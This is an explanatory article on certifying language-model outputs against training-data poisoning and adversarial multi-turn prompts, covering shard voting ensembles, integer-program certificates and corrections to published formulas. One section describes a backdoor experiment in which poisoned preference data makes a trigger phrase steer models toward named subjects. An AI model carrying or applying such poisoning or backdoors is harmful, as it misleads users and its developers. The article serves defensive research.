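# Certifying the robustness of multi-turn language model outputs, and the limits of exact verification

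## What a guarantee on a conversation says, and how integer programs are solved

Robustness certification is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, rather than test, that a model's output will stay within stated limits even when someone tries to push it outside them. Most of its results concern classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. Language models are harder to certify, and conversations with them are harder still. Nearly all the work on whole conversations dates from 2025 and 2026.

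A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. At each turn, the model's input is the new message plus all earlier messages and replies, so an early change can affect every later reply. There are too many cases to test them all. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, assume a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and replies of about 100 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies to a single message.

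### Two attackers

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and by how much. The permitted amount is called the attacker's budget. Two threat models matter for conversations.

In one setting, the attacker tampers with the training data but does not interfere with the conversation, so the user may be innocent. Ghitu and Wicker assume this attacker knows the architecture, the dataset and the order of training, and can add or delete any training examples up to a fixed number. The limit covers additions and deletions combined, so overwriting one example counts as two changes.

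In the other, the attacker is the user. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) allows this attacker to see the state of the conversation before choosing each message, but every message must be within a small edit distance of some reference message. The main experiments allow five character edits.

These attackers call for different kinds of guarantee. If training and prediction are reproducible, a given change to the training data either alters a reply or doesn't, so we can guarantee that the reply stays the same up to some number of changes. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) insists on reproducibility for this reason, although it studies classifiers. When a user attacks through prompts, the model usually picks its tokens partly at random,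 so the natural guarantee is a probability.

### Certificates, radii and what "tight" means

A certificate is a computed and proven statement that no attack within the budget can break a stated property of the output. Suppose a support chatbot tells a customer that refunds arrive within five days. "No three changes to the training data alter this answer" is a certificate with a budget of three. The property here is that the answer does not change at all, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability. They also certify validity, which means that the attacker cannot cause one particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, even if the output changes in other ways.

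The radius is the smallest budget with which an attack could succeed. If some set of six changes alters the refund answer and no smaller set does, the radius is six, and the answer is safe at every budget below six but not at six itself. The radius is usually unknown, so a method computes a lower bound on it. The bound is sound if it never exceeds the radius, so four would be sound here but seven would not. A sound bound is tight if some permitted attack with that budget succeeds, so only six would be tight here.

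A verification method is exact if it always ends with the true answer, here six, however long that takes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call verifiers "complete" if they always settle the question and "incomplete" if they may return "unknown". They add that probabilistic verifiers are not strictly sound, because they have a very small chance, typically 0.01%, of wrongly approving a model. A certificate from a probabilistic verifier has to include a confidence level.

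A certificate is tight or exact only relative to a threat model. Chen and colleagues certify a group of models that vote on each prediction, and they prove that their certificate is tight. The solution to their program is an attack that does the computed damage, so that figure cannot exceed the true maximum. The solution is also optimal, so no attack allowed by the threat model does more. But the threat model gives the attacker complete control of any voting model whose training data has changed by even one example. Real training is presumably less fragile, so a tight bound can still overstate the damage to a real system.

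### From one turn to many

Suppose the three turns of a conversation have radii of six, four and nine changes to the training data, each computed on the unaltered history. If the attacker succeeds by altering any one reply, the radius of the conversation is the minimum, four. This follows by induction. With three changes the attacker cannot alter the first reply. The second turn then starts from an unaltered history, so its radius of four applies and the second reply cannot change either. The same reasoning applies to the third reply. The bound is tight because four changes are enough to alter the second reply.

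Ghitu and Wicker apply this rule to single tokens, taking the minimum of the radii over the first k tokens of a reply. They explain why the certificate for the token of interest is not enough by itself. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the nine before it are fixed, so it is unsound if an attacker can change the third. In the three-turn example, the claim that the third reply withstands eight changes is likewise unproven, because four changes rewrite the second reply and the radius of nine no longer applies after that.

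A minimum does not work for probabilities, because each further turn gives the attacker another chance. Liu and colleagues show that if each turn ends safely with probability at least p, all k turns end safely with probability at least pᵏ. By the chain rule, the probability that every turn is safe equals the probability that the first is safe, times the probability that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. Each factor is at least p. The proof does not assume that turns are independent, but it does require p to hold in every safe state to which the attacker could steer the conversation. An estimate made on opening messages alone does not meet that condition.

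Another method is to add the failure probabilities. If turn t goes wrong with probability at most qₜ against any permitted attacker, then at least one of the k turns goes wrong with probability at most q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ, however the turns depend on one another. This requires only a bound on each turn's overall failure rate, not a bound for every state. For example, if two turns each fail in 5% of conversations, but never in the same ones, both go well in 90% of conversations. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.95 gives 0.9025, which is too high to be a sound lower bound, while subtracting the summed failure probabilities from 1 gives exactly 0.90.

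Where the stronger condition does hold, the product is never worse than the sum, and over long conversations it is a good deal better:

| Turns | Product, 0.95 per turn | Sum, 0.95 per turn | Product, 0.99 per turn | Sum, 0.99 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the 0.95 column that a conversation has to stop after two turns to keep 90% safety. They keep the sum mainly because it gives a rule of thumb for conversation length: the number of turns allowed is the tolerated risk divided by the failure probability per turn. A 10% tolerance and a 2% failure rate, for example, allow five turns. Whether any method can improve on the product depends on what one assumes about the model.

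### Any turn or every turn

So far, a single bad turn has counted as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues define safety this way, and the definition fits a user who wants one set of dangerous instructions and will leave once they have it. Ghitu and Wicker's multi-turn certificate instead counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the poisoned answer in every turn. In their example, a user receives the advice about bleach and ammonia and replies, "Are you sure?" If the model then corrects itself, the attack has failed.

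The choice of criterion changes the conversation's radius. In the earlier example, where the three turns had radii of six, four and nine, the conversation's radius was four under the any-turn criterion. An attacker who must alter all three replies must alter the first, which takes at least six changes. The third turn's radius of nine doesn't raise this bound to nine, because it assumes that the first two replies are unaltered, and this attacker has altered both.

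The gap is even wider with probabilities. If each of twenty turns fails with probability at most 5%, whatever safe state the conversation is in, the any-turn guarantee allows up to a 64% chance that at least one fails. The probability that all twenty fail is at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the probability that the first one fails.

The any-turn criterion seems right for most safety purposes, since a user may act on a dangerous answer before questioning it. The every-turn criterion has a narrower use, for harms that require the model to persist. It also requires the attacker to cover all the turns from a single budget, a constraint that an integer program can exploit.

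### How a solver finds the worst attack

Finding the worst attack on several outputs at once is an optimisation problem with many yes-or-no choices, one for each piece of training data the attacker could corrupt. A mixed integer linear program (MILP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers.

Here is a made-up case with three variables. A company tests its chatbot on 108 conversations: 60 about billing, 28 about delivery and 20 about returns. Five changes to the training data would spoil all the billing conversations, four would spoil the delivery ones and three the returns. The attacker has a budget of eight. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 if the attacker goes after billing, delivery and returns respectively, and 0 if not. The worst attack is the solution of:

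maximise 60x₁ + 28x₂ + 20x₃

subject to 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 8, with each x equal to 0 or 1.

Three binary variables allow eight combinations, few enough to check by hand, but fifty allow about 10¹⁵, so commercial and academic solvers rely on a method called branch and bound. *Introduction and Concepts*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, explains the method step by step.

The solver first relaxes the problem by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting each x take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The best relaxed attack uses five changes on billing and the other three on delivery, which is enough for three quarters of that topic, for a total of 60 + 21 = 81. The original problem doesn't allow an attack on three quarters of a topic, but the relaxed problem still permits every genuine attack, so no genuine attack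 can spoil more than 81 conversations.

The solver then branches on x₂, which has the fractional value ¾, by splitting the problem into one where x₂ = 0 and one where x₂ = 1. (If a variable has a wider range, the solver splits it at the whole numbers on either side of the fractional value. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a widely used solver, gives the example of a variable at 5.7, which must be at most 5 in one branch and at least 6 in the other.) With x₂ = 0, the best attack takes billing and returns, uses all eight changes and spoils 80 conversations. Its values are all whole numbers, so it is a genuine attack, and the solver records it as the best so far, or incumbent. With x₂ = 1, four changes remain, enough for four fifths of billing, and the total is 28 + 48 = 76 conversations.

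That last solution is fractional, but the solver doesn't need to split the branch further, because no attack in it can spoil more than 76 conversations and the solver has already found an attack that spoils 80. It prunes the branch, which leaves no branches open. The worst attack with eight changes therefore spoils 80 of the 108 conversations, and at least 28 survive any such attack.

Solvers add a good deal to this basic scheme. According to Gurobi's primer, the addition that experts generally credit most for recent progress is cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. In the example, billing and delivery together would require nine changes, which is over budget, so any genuine attack must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. With that constraint added, the relaxed problem gives 80 and the solver doesn't have to branch. But integer programming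 is NP-hard, and every known general algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Stopping the solver early

Large programs often outlast the time available, so it matters what one can still claim after interrupting a run. At any moment the solver has two numbers to report. One is the value of the incumbent, the best attack found so far. The other is the solver bound, the largest relaxed value among the end points of the search tree. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* confirms that the true optimum always lies between the two. (Gurobi's primer and the Cambridge chapter both minimise, so for them the incumbent is the upper number and the bound the lower. For an attacker who maximises damage, the positions swap.)

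Suppose someone stops the run on the 108 conversations right after the first relaxation, when the solver has found only the obvious attack on billing. The incumbent is 60 and the bound is 81. Subtracting the bound from 108 gives a certificate that at least 27 conversations survive, which is sound but not tight, since the true figure is 28. Subtracting the incumbent would give a false guarantee of 48, because the solver has not yet found the attack on billing and returns that leaves only 28.

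The incumbent still shows that no sound certificate could exceed 48, which limits how much a longer run could gain.

Chen and colleagues take this approach. Their certificate is the number of test predictions minus the largest number that an attacker could change. They let Gurobi run for two seconds per test sample and note that longer runs generally give tighter bounds. Interrupting a run makes the certificate looser but keeps it sound, provided that the number subtracted is the solver's upper bound. Subtracting the bound is safer even when the solver reports success, because solvers also stop once the gap between the bound and the incumbent falls below a set tolerance.

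## Certifying one reply by a vote of separately trained models

If one model learns from all the training data, any altered example could affect every weight, and it is hard to prove anything about the resulting model. The usual solution is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. An attacker who alters a few examples then affects only a few of the models, and counting the votes shows how many the attacker would have to change to alter the outcome. The method began with image classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker extended it to text in February 2026, first for single tokens and then for phrases and whole replies.

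### Splitting the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into disjoint parts, or shards. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a shard based only on its content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of shards. If the rule used an example's position in a list instead, inserting one example near the top would push all the later ones into different shards, and a single change would affect every model.

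They then train one model on each shard. At prediction time every model votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting an example changes only one shard, so it changes at most one vote. Overwriting an example can change two votes, because the new version may land in a different shard, so the budget counts an overwrite as two changes.

The argument holds only if an untouched shard always produces exactly the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each shard before training and use the shard's number as the random seed. The seed for picking a language model's tokens must also stay fixed, or an untouched model's vote could change by chance.

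### From a lead in votes to a certificate

Levine and Feizi, like Chen and colleagues, assume the worst case, in which one altered example gives the attacker control of that shard's vote. The attacker does the most damage by moving that vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Since k changes shrink the lead by at most 2k, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes withstands them. A lead of exactly 2k can end in a tie, in which case the tie-breaking rule decides the result.

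Suppose 20 models vote on the next word after "Refunds arrive within". Ten choose "five", six choose "seven", three choose "ten" and one chooses "thirty". If one model switches from "five" to "seven", "five" still leads by nine to seven. If two switch, the words tie at eight. So "five" is certain to win after any one changed vote, but after any two only if ties go to "five".

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible lead, so the certificate can never exceed half the number of shards. More shards raise that limit but leave each model less training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 shards and could certify half of the test images against nine changes. With 250 shards, accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate to five. With 1,000 shards, the vote was right on only 45% of the images. On handwritten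 digits, which are easier to classify, 3,000 shards of about 20 images each still gave 93% accuracy and a median certificate of 509 changes.

Small shards are enough for language models because each voter starts from a pretrained model and only has to be fine-tuned on its shard. However, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All the voters share the same pretrained weights, so poisoned pretraining data could affect all of them at once.

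Certificates based on voting usually assume that one changed training example is enough to control a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to switch each model's vote to each class. An integer program then finds the fewest flips that would change the winner. On CIFAR-10, ten shards withstood a median of 219 flipped labels, while 1,000 shards withstood 173. Under the usual assumption, ten shards could never be certified against more than five flips. These figures are for label flips on image classifiers, and the calculation treats the networks as infinitely wide. Without a comparable calculation for language models, certificates for text still have to assume that one change is enough.

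Other work keeps the assumption but changes the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several models, so their training sets overlap. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the two leading classes, so models that first voted for another class can still affect the result. Ghitu and Wicker use the run-off as a baseline for stability.

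### Keeping out one particular answer

A company may accept its support chatbot changing an answer from "five days" to "seven", as long as it doesn't say "thirty". Guaranteeing this requires a certificate of validity rather than stability. Ghitu and Wicker compute such certificates with a method they call Targeted Partition Aggregation.

The validity radius is the fewest votes that must move to the target for it to win. If the target starts with vₜ votes and m more move to it, it ends with vₜ + m, and every rival must end with at most vₜ + m − 1. Any rival above that level has to lose the excess, and the attacker has only m captured votes with which to remove it. The radius is therefore the smallest m for which

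Σ max(0, v_c − (vₜ + m − 1)) ≤ m,

where the sum runs over all the rivals c. Giving a captured vote to anyone but the target would only make the attacker's task harder, so this count is exact as long as one change captures one vote.

In the refund example, "thirty" starts with one vote. Moving five votes to it would give it six, so "five" would have to drop from ten votes to five and "seven" from six to five. That takes six votes, and the attacker has moved only five. With six moved votes the target reaches seven. Now "five" has to lose four votes and "seven" none, so the attack succeeds. The radius is six and the answer is safe from "thirty" at a budget of five, although two changes are enough to unsettle "five". (This counts only an outright win for the target. If ties went to "thirty", five moved votes would be enough and the certificate would cover four changes.)

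The integer program of Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduces to the same count when moving any vote takes one change. They also prove that, to certify stability, it is enough to find the fewest changes each other class needs to overtake the current winner, ignoring the rest. This shortcut doesn't give the exact radius for a named target. For example, "thirty" can overtake "five" with five moved votes, but it is then tied with "seven" at six votes each.

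### An error in the published formula

Ghitu and Wicker calculate the radius in phases. The attacker first takes votes from the leading rival until it is level with the second, giving them all to the target. The attacker then lowers both of those rivals to the level of the third, and so on until the target is ahead. Let Φ be the target's vote count at the start of the last phase, s the number of rivals that lose votes in that phase, and V their common level when it starts. Their formula is

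r = Φ + ⌊(V − Φ + 1) · s / (s + 1)⌋,

and their theorem states that every attack with a budget of up to r fails.

Hand counts contradict the theorem because Φ includes the votes the target had before the attack. Apart from rounding, the formula therefore gives the target's final vote level, when it should give the number of votes moved. The comparison that follows is not in the paper.

In the refund example, the first phase moves four votes from "five" to "thirty", which leaves "five" and "seven" with six votes each and "thirty" with five. The last phase has Φ = 5, s = 2 and V = 6, so r = 5 + ⌊4/3⌋ = 6. But six changes are enough for "thirty" to win, so the formula overstates the safe budget by one.

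The error is small there because the target began with one vote. If 20 models give ten votes to the safe answer, eight to the target and two to something else, then Φ = 8, s = 1 and V = 10, so r = 8 + ⌊3/2⌋ = 9. But moving two votes from the safe answer to the target makes the target win by ten to eight, so a certificate against nine changes is unsound.

The repair is to calculate x, the number of votes that must move in the last phase. After those moves, the target has Φ + x votes and the s rivals average V − x/s. The target wins outright once Φ + x ≥ V − x/s + 1, so x must be at least (V − Φ + 1) · s / (s + 1), rounded up because rounding down can leave the target one vote short. Subtracting the target's original votes from its final total gives the number of votes moved, which is 7 − 1 = 6 in the first example and 10 − 8 = 2 in the second, matching the hand counts.

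If the experimental code follows the printed formula, the reported radii are too high wherever the target already had many votes. For a target that starts with no votes, the formula's radius is never too high and is sometimes too low by one.

### From one token to a whole reply

To write a reply, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and all continue from that shared text. Each position has its own radius, calculated on the unaltered reply.

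The smallest of these radii is a sound bound for stability, by the same induction as for the turns of a conversation. While the earlier tokens are unaltered, every untouched model receives the same text and votes as before. Ghitu and Wicker's printed proof shows that a budget equal to the smallest radius is enough to change some token, which establishes that the bound is tight but not that it is sound.

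They also use the minimum of the radii for harmful phrases, where it is a weaker bound than necessary. Suppose the phrase is "mix bleach with ammonia" and each word is one token. To produce it, the attacker must use one altered training set to win four votes in a row, each on text that already contains the earlier words of the phrase. The attack therefore needs at least as many changes as the hardest position requires, so the maximum of the radii is a sound lower bound. This also goes beyond what Ghitu and Wicker prove, but it follows directly from their threat model.

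The minimum and maximum radius can differ greatly. Suppose the four radii are seven, five, zero and four. The third is zero because most models would write "with" after "mix bleach" without any attack. The minimum is therefore zero, which certifies nothing, while the maximum of seven shows that six changes cannot produce the phrase. Nearly every harmful sentence contains a predictable word, so the minimum will often be close to useless for long phrases.

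Even the maximum can be too low, because different positions may depend on different models. For example, with seven models and a target of two tokens, models 1, 2 and 3 might vote for a safe word at the first position, models 4 and 5 for the target, and models 6 and 7 for some other word. An attacker can win this position with a single change only by capturing model 1, 2 or 3. At the second position, models 4, 5 and 6 vote for the safe word, models 1 and 2 for the target, and models 3 and 7 for another word, so a single change works only if it captures model 4, 5 or 6. Both radii are one, but no single model works for both positions, so the attack takes two changes. Finding such conflicts requires a calculation over all the positions together.

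### Voting on phrases

Voting token by token is slow because no model can continue until all of them have voted. Ghitu and Wicker instead let each model write several tokens by itself before the models vote once between whole phrases. The vote counts work as before, with phrases in place of tokens.

Certifying validity token by token requires prompting every model again at each position of the harmful text, so voting on five-token phrases instead cuts the number of rounds by a factor of five. Phrases don't reduce the computation for stability, because each model's reply is generated once and stored whichever way the votes are counted.

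The drawback is that two phrases count as the same only if every token matches, so "I'm sorry, I can't help" and "Sorry, I cannot help" split the vote. If each model has a 90% chance of staying with the most common wording at each token, about 59% of the models (12 out of 20) would agree on a five-token phrase, but only 12% (two or three out of 20) would agree on a 20-token phrase. If three models agree and the other 17 each write a different phrase, an attacker who controls two of the three can make a harmful phrase win by two votes to one.

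In tests with 20 shards and five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker found guarantees similar to those of token voting over the first ten tokens. Later phrases were more robust, although scattered votes would be expected to make them less so. When they examined the replies, they found that the models tended to fall back on a stock refusal, which made their votes agree again. Some of the measured robustness therefore comes from models declining to answer, and they add that having little data per shard makes this worse.

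Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, measured how much shared behavior can be lost when models must agree on exact wording. They trained two models to end every reply with a joke, one introducing it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". They then generated text by keeping only the probability that both models gave to each token. A joke appeared in 5 of 128 replies. When they counted similar continuations as agreement, a joke appeared in 111.

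Their fix would not work in a voting certificate as it stands, because it lets one model's proposed continuations raise another model's probabilities. A single compromised model could then influence more than its own vote. A safer version would group finished phrases by meaning, using a fixed rule that the attacker cannot change, and count votes for each group. Each shard would still control one vote, and the 2k + 1 rule would still hold. But the certificate would then cover meaning only as the grouping rule defines it, so a poor rule would make the certificate less useful.

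### Choosing a tool with 500 models

The largest test of the method concerns AI agents, which act by calling external tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They adapted all 16 layers in one version and only the last three in the other.

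| | Untrained model | 500 models, all layers | 500 models, last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | none | 249 | 163 |
| Time per query on one GPU | 0.3 s | 150 s | about 25 s |

They counted every other valid tool as a harmful target. Validity in this experiment therefore measures whether the tool choice is stable and does not measure whether it is right. An ensemble that picks the wrong tool in a third of cases can have a large certificate for a wrong answer.

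A radius of 249 is almost the highest possible with 500 shards, and means that at least 496 of the 500 models chose the same tool in the median case. If the reported radius is the smallest over all the wrong tools, the error in the printed formula can have inflated it by no more than about four. Some of those tools would have had no votes, and the formula doesn't overstate the radius for them. With at least 496 votes for the winner, no other tool could have had more than four. This argument is less reassuring for the median of 163, where the votes were more spread out.

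Ghitu and Wicker describe 249 changes as 0.5% of the training set. For an attacker who overwrites existing examples, the number is about 124, since each overwrite counts as two changes. The ceiling depends only on the number of shards, so enlarging them does not add the protection that a reader might infer from the percentage. The absolute number probably matters more than the percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

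The 67% accuracy is clearly higher than the untrained model's. A comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would be more informative, because it would show how much splitting the examples lowers accuracy.

### What the vote costs to run

Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed all 500 models in under two hours on a single GPU, but answering each query takes 500 times the computation of a single model. One model answers in 0.3 seconds, so 500 take 150 seconds if they run one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds, but it would require enough hardware for 500 models and wouldn't reduce the total computation.

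Freezing the early layers makes the ensemble nearly six times faster, presumably because all the models share the frozen layers, which need to run only once per query. It also lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points and the median radius by about a third.

Another option is to train a single new model, or student, on the ensemble's replies and deploy only that. Narang and colleagues do this with models that they train on separate data sources. In one test, two sources both taught their models to end replies with a joke, but each taught a different unwanted prefix. The combined models kept the joke in 305 of 320 replies and the student in 301, and neither ever produced a prefix. This result does not certify the student. A certificate could in principle carry over from the ensemble, because if the prompts are fixed and no attack within the budget can change any reply used for training, the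 student's training data stays the same, and so does the student. But the budget would have to be smaller than the smallest radius of any token in thousands of replies, which is likely to be close to zero.

### Tests against backdoors

Certificates describe the worst case, so Ghitu and Wicker also tested a backdoor attack, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In a public Anthropic dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, they altered about a tenth of the preferred replies so that the trigger "What do you think?" would lead the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured success as the increase in how often the model mentioned the subject when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on clean data.

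Voting with 20 shards reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness in token selection. The highest success rate for a single model was 48.9%, for OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject, and the ensemble reduced it to 5.73%. For Qwen1.5-4B with immigration, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma2-2B resisted the attack fairly well by itself, with a highest rate of 13.3%, which the ensemble reduced to 1.11%.

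No certificate explains these results, because twenty shards can guarantee stability against at most nine changes, or ten with a favourable tie, and the attacker here altered a tenth of the dataset. Every shard presumably contained poison. The improvement may have come from each model seeing only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would matter if an attack needs a certain absolute number of them, as Souly and colleagues found. It may also have come from shorter training. Each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, which keeps the total computation equal, but a model with so little training may learn less of everything, including the behaviour its developers want. The attacker also did not try to exploit the split, for example by concentrating the poison in a majority of the shards.

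A certificate applies to one exact prompt. If that prompt contains a backdoor trigger and the vote on it has a large enough lead, a few poisoned examples cannot have decided the answer. A certificate for the same prompt without the trigger gives no such assurance, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot check the right prompt in advance. Two seemingly opposed positions in the literature are therefore compatible. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open, while according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting does protect against them, assuming the trigger works only if the attacker has also poisoned the training data.

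Counting the attacker's budget in examples also works badly for some attackers. Narang and colleagues consider a developer who buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers, one of whom may have corrupted all of its data. Hashing would spread that supplier's examples across all the shards, making the certificate worthless. If the developer instead gave each supplier its own shard, the attacker would control only one vote however many examples it had altered, and a lead of 2k + 1 votes would withstand k corrupt suppliers. The developer would need at least three suppliers to withstand one corrupt one, and would have to be sure that no two were the same company under different names.

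## Certifying many predictions at once against one poisoning attack

A certificate for one reply assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that reply. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of customers may care more about how many answers one attack could spoil, and adding up separate certificates overestimates that number. In 2022 Chen and colleagues showed how to compute a better estimate with an integer program. They worked with image classifiers and tables of bank and electricity data, and Ghitu and Wicker later adapted the program to language models.

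### One poisoned dataset for every prediction

The attacker must choose one poisoned dataset before the model predicts anything, so every prediction is made under the same attack. Separate certificates don't account for this, because each is computed against the worst attack for its own input, even if no single attack could do all that damage.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three models that vote on three photos:

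| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| Photo 2 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Photo 3 | cat | cat | dog | cat |

Suppose the attacker can capture one model. On any one photo, capturing a model that votes "cat" changes the result to "dog", so separate certificates guarantee none of the three predictions. But capturing model 1 doesn't change the result on photo 1, where it already votes "dog", and the same is true of model 2 on photo 2 and model 3 on photo 3. Every attack leaves the result on one photo unchanged, so a joint calculation certifies one prediction out of three.

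The joint guarantee gives only a number and doesn't identify the surviving photo, which depends on the model that the attacker picks. It therefore suits a developer who wants to limit the total damage. An attacker who targets one particular answer can still use the whole budget on it, and only the separate certificate covers that case.

### The program

Suppose that G models, each trained on its own shard, vote on M test inputs, and that the attacker can add or delete r training examples. As in the voting certificates for single replies, one changed example is enough to capture a model. Let a_g equal 1 if the attacker captures model g, and 0 if not. For input j, let Vⱼ(y) be the number of votes for class y before the attack, V′ⱼ(y) the highest number that y could have after it, and ŷⱼ the original winner, for which V′ⱼ is the lowest number. The program is:

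maximise the number of inputs j for which some rival y has V′ⱼ(y) > V′ⱼ(ŷⱼ)

subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + a_G ≤ r, with each a_g equal to 0 or 1,

V′ⱼ(ŷⱼ) = Vⱼ(ŷⱼ) − the number of captured models that voted for ŷⱼ,

V′ⱼ(y) = Vⱼ(y) + the number of captured models that did not vote for y.

The last line gives all the captured votes to every rival at once. This doesn't exaggerate the attack, because one successful rival is enough to change a prediction, and the attacker can favour a different rival on each input. (A tie also counts as a change if the tie-breaking rule favours the rival.)

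If the optimum is D, any attack within the budget leaves at least M − D predictions unchanged, though some of those may have been wrong to begin with. To certify accuracy, the program counts only the inputs that the ensemble classified correctly. The guaranteed number of correct predictions is then the number of these inputs minus the new optimum.

The number of inputs on which the attack succeeds is not a linear expression, so the solver needs another yes-or-no variable, z, for each pair of input and rival class. Suppose a rival must gain ten votes on the leader to win. A captured model adds two votes to this gain if it voted for the leader, one if it voted for a third class and none if it already voted for the rival. The constraint 10z ≤ gain then allows z to equal 1 only if the attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues get the same effect with a large constant. Before solving, they also remove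 every input on which the leader is too far ahead for r captured models to change the result.

### From training examples to shards

The first version of the program covers ordinary bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. A training example can appear in several samples, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every example. With N examples, there are 2ᴺ combinations before applying the budget, and N is 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

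Ordinary bagging is also a weak defence, because an attacker can choose the examples that appear in the most samples. Once the changes affect more than half of the models, no prediction can be certified. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, this happened at a budget of five.

Hashing the data into separate shards helps with both problems. Each example belongs to one shard, and it makes no difference which example in a shard the attacker changes. The program therefore needs only one variable per shard, and the number of combinations falls from 2ᴺ to 2ᴳ, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 shards. At the same budget of five, separate certificates covered 7,268 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test predictions.

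Chen and colleagues' general method, hash bagging, also allows limited overlap between shards. For example, a developer with 50,000 examples may want 100 models that each train on about 1,000 of them. One hash function splits the data into 50 shards, and a second splits the same data into another 50. Each added or deleted example then affects at most two models, one from each split, and the program has a separate budget constraint for each split. In their tests, robustness was highest when the shards covered all the data without overlapping, and it declined slightly as the overlap grew.

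The paper gives N/(2Γ) as the minimum number of changes an attacker needs to reach more than half of the models when no training example reaches more than Γ of them. The N, which is the number of training examples, should be G, the number of models. Since r changes reach at most rΓ models, reaching more than G/2 of them requires r > G/(2Γ). With 50 separate shards on CIFAR-10, the printed formula gives 25,000 changes, but 26 are enough. This correction is not in the paper, and it doesn't affect the certificates, which don't use the formula.

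### Why the program is hard to solve

Chen and colleagues state that the program is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. They are right, but their proof goes in the wrong direction. In their appendix, they rewrite the program as a standard binary integer program and point out that such programs are hard in general. This shows that an integer programming solver can compute the certificate, but not that computing it is hard, because easy problems can also be written as integer programs.

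The certificate of Mohgaonkar and colleagues for a single input is one such case. A naive search through their integer program takes time exponential in the number of shards multiplied by the number of classes. But they show that it reduces to a knapsack problem, in which each shard offers a few options, and each option requires flipping some number of labels and gains zero, one or two votes. Because the gains are small whole numbers, the problem can be solved with a table of the fewest flips needed to reach each total number of votes gained. For each class, this takes time that grows with the square of the number of shards.

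A valid proof has to start from a problem already known to be hard and express it as a certification problem. The following proof, which is not in the paper, uses the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a social network contains a group of a given size whose members are all friends with each other.

Given a network of 2r + 3 people, we create one shard for each person and one test input for each pair of friends. Each input has two classes, "yes" and "no". On the input for Ann and Bob, only their shards vote "no", and the other 2r + 1 vote "yes". If the attacker captures r of the "yes" shards, "no" wins by r + 2 votes to r + 1. If Ann's shard is among the r captured, capturing it changes no vote because it already votes "no", and "yes" still wins by at least r + 2 to r + 1.

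An attack therefore flips exactly those inputs for which it leaves both friends' shards alone. It leaves r + 3 people's shards alone, so it can flip at most (r + 3)(r + 2)/2 inputs, the number of pairs among those people. It reaches that number only if all r + 3 are friends with one another. The optimum of the program shows whether the network contains a clique of r + 3 people. To test for a clique of another size, one can add people who are friends with everyone or with no one until the size being tested equals the number of people whose shards the attack leaves alone. A fast exact method for collective certificates would therefore solve the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

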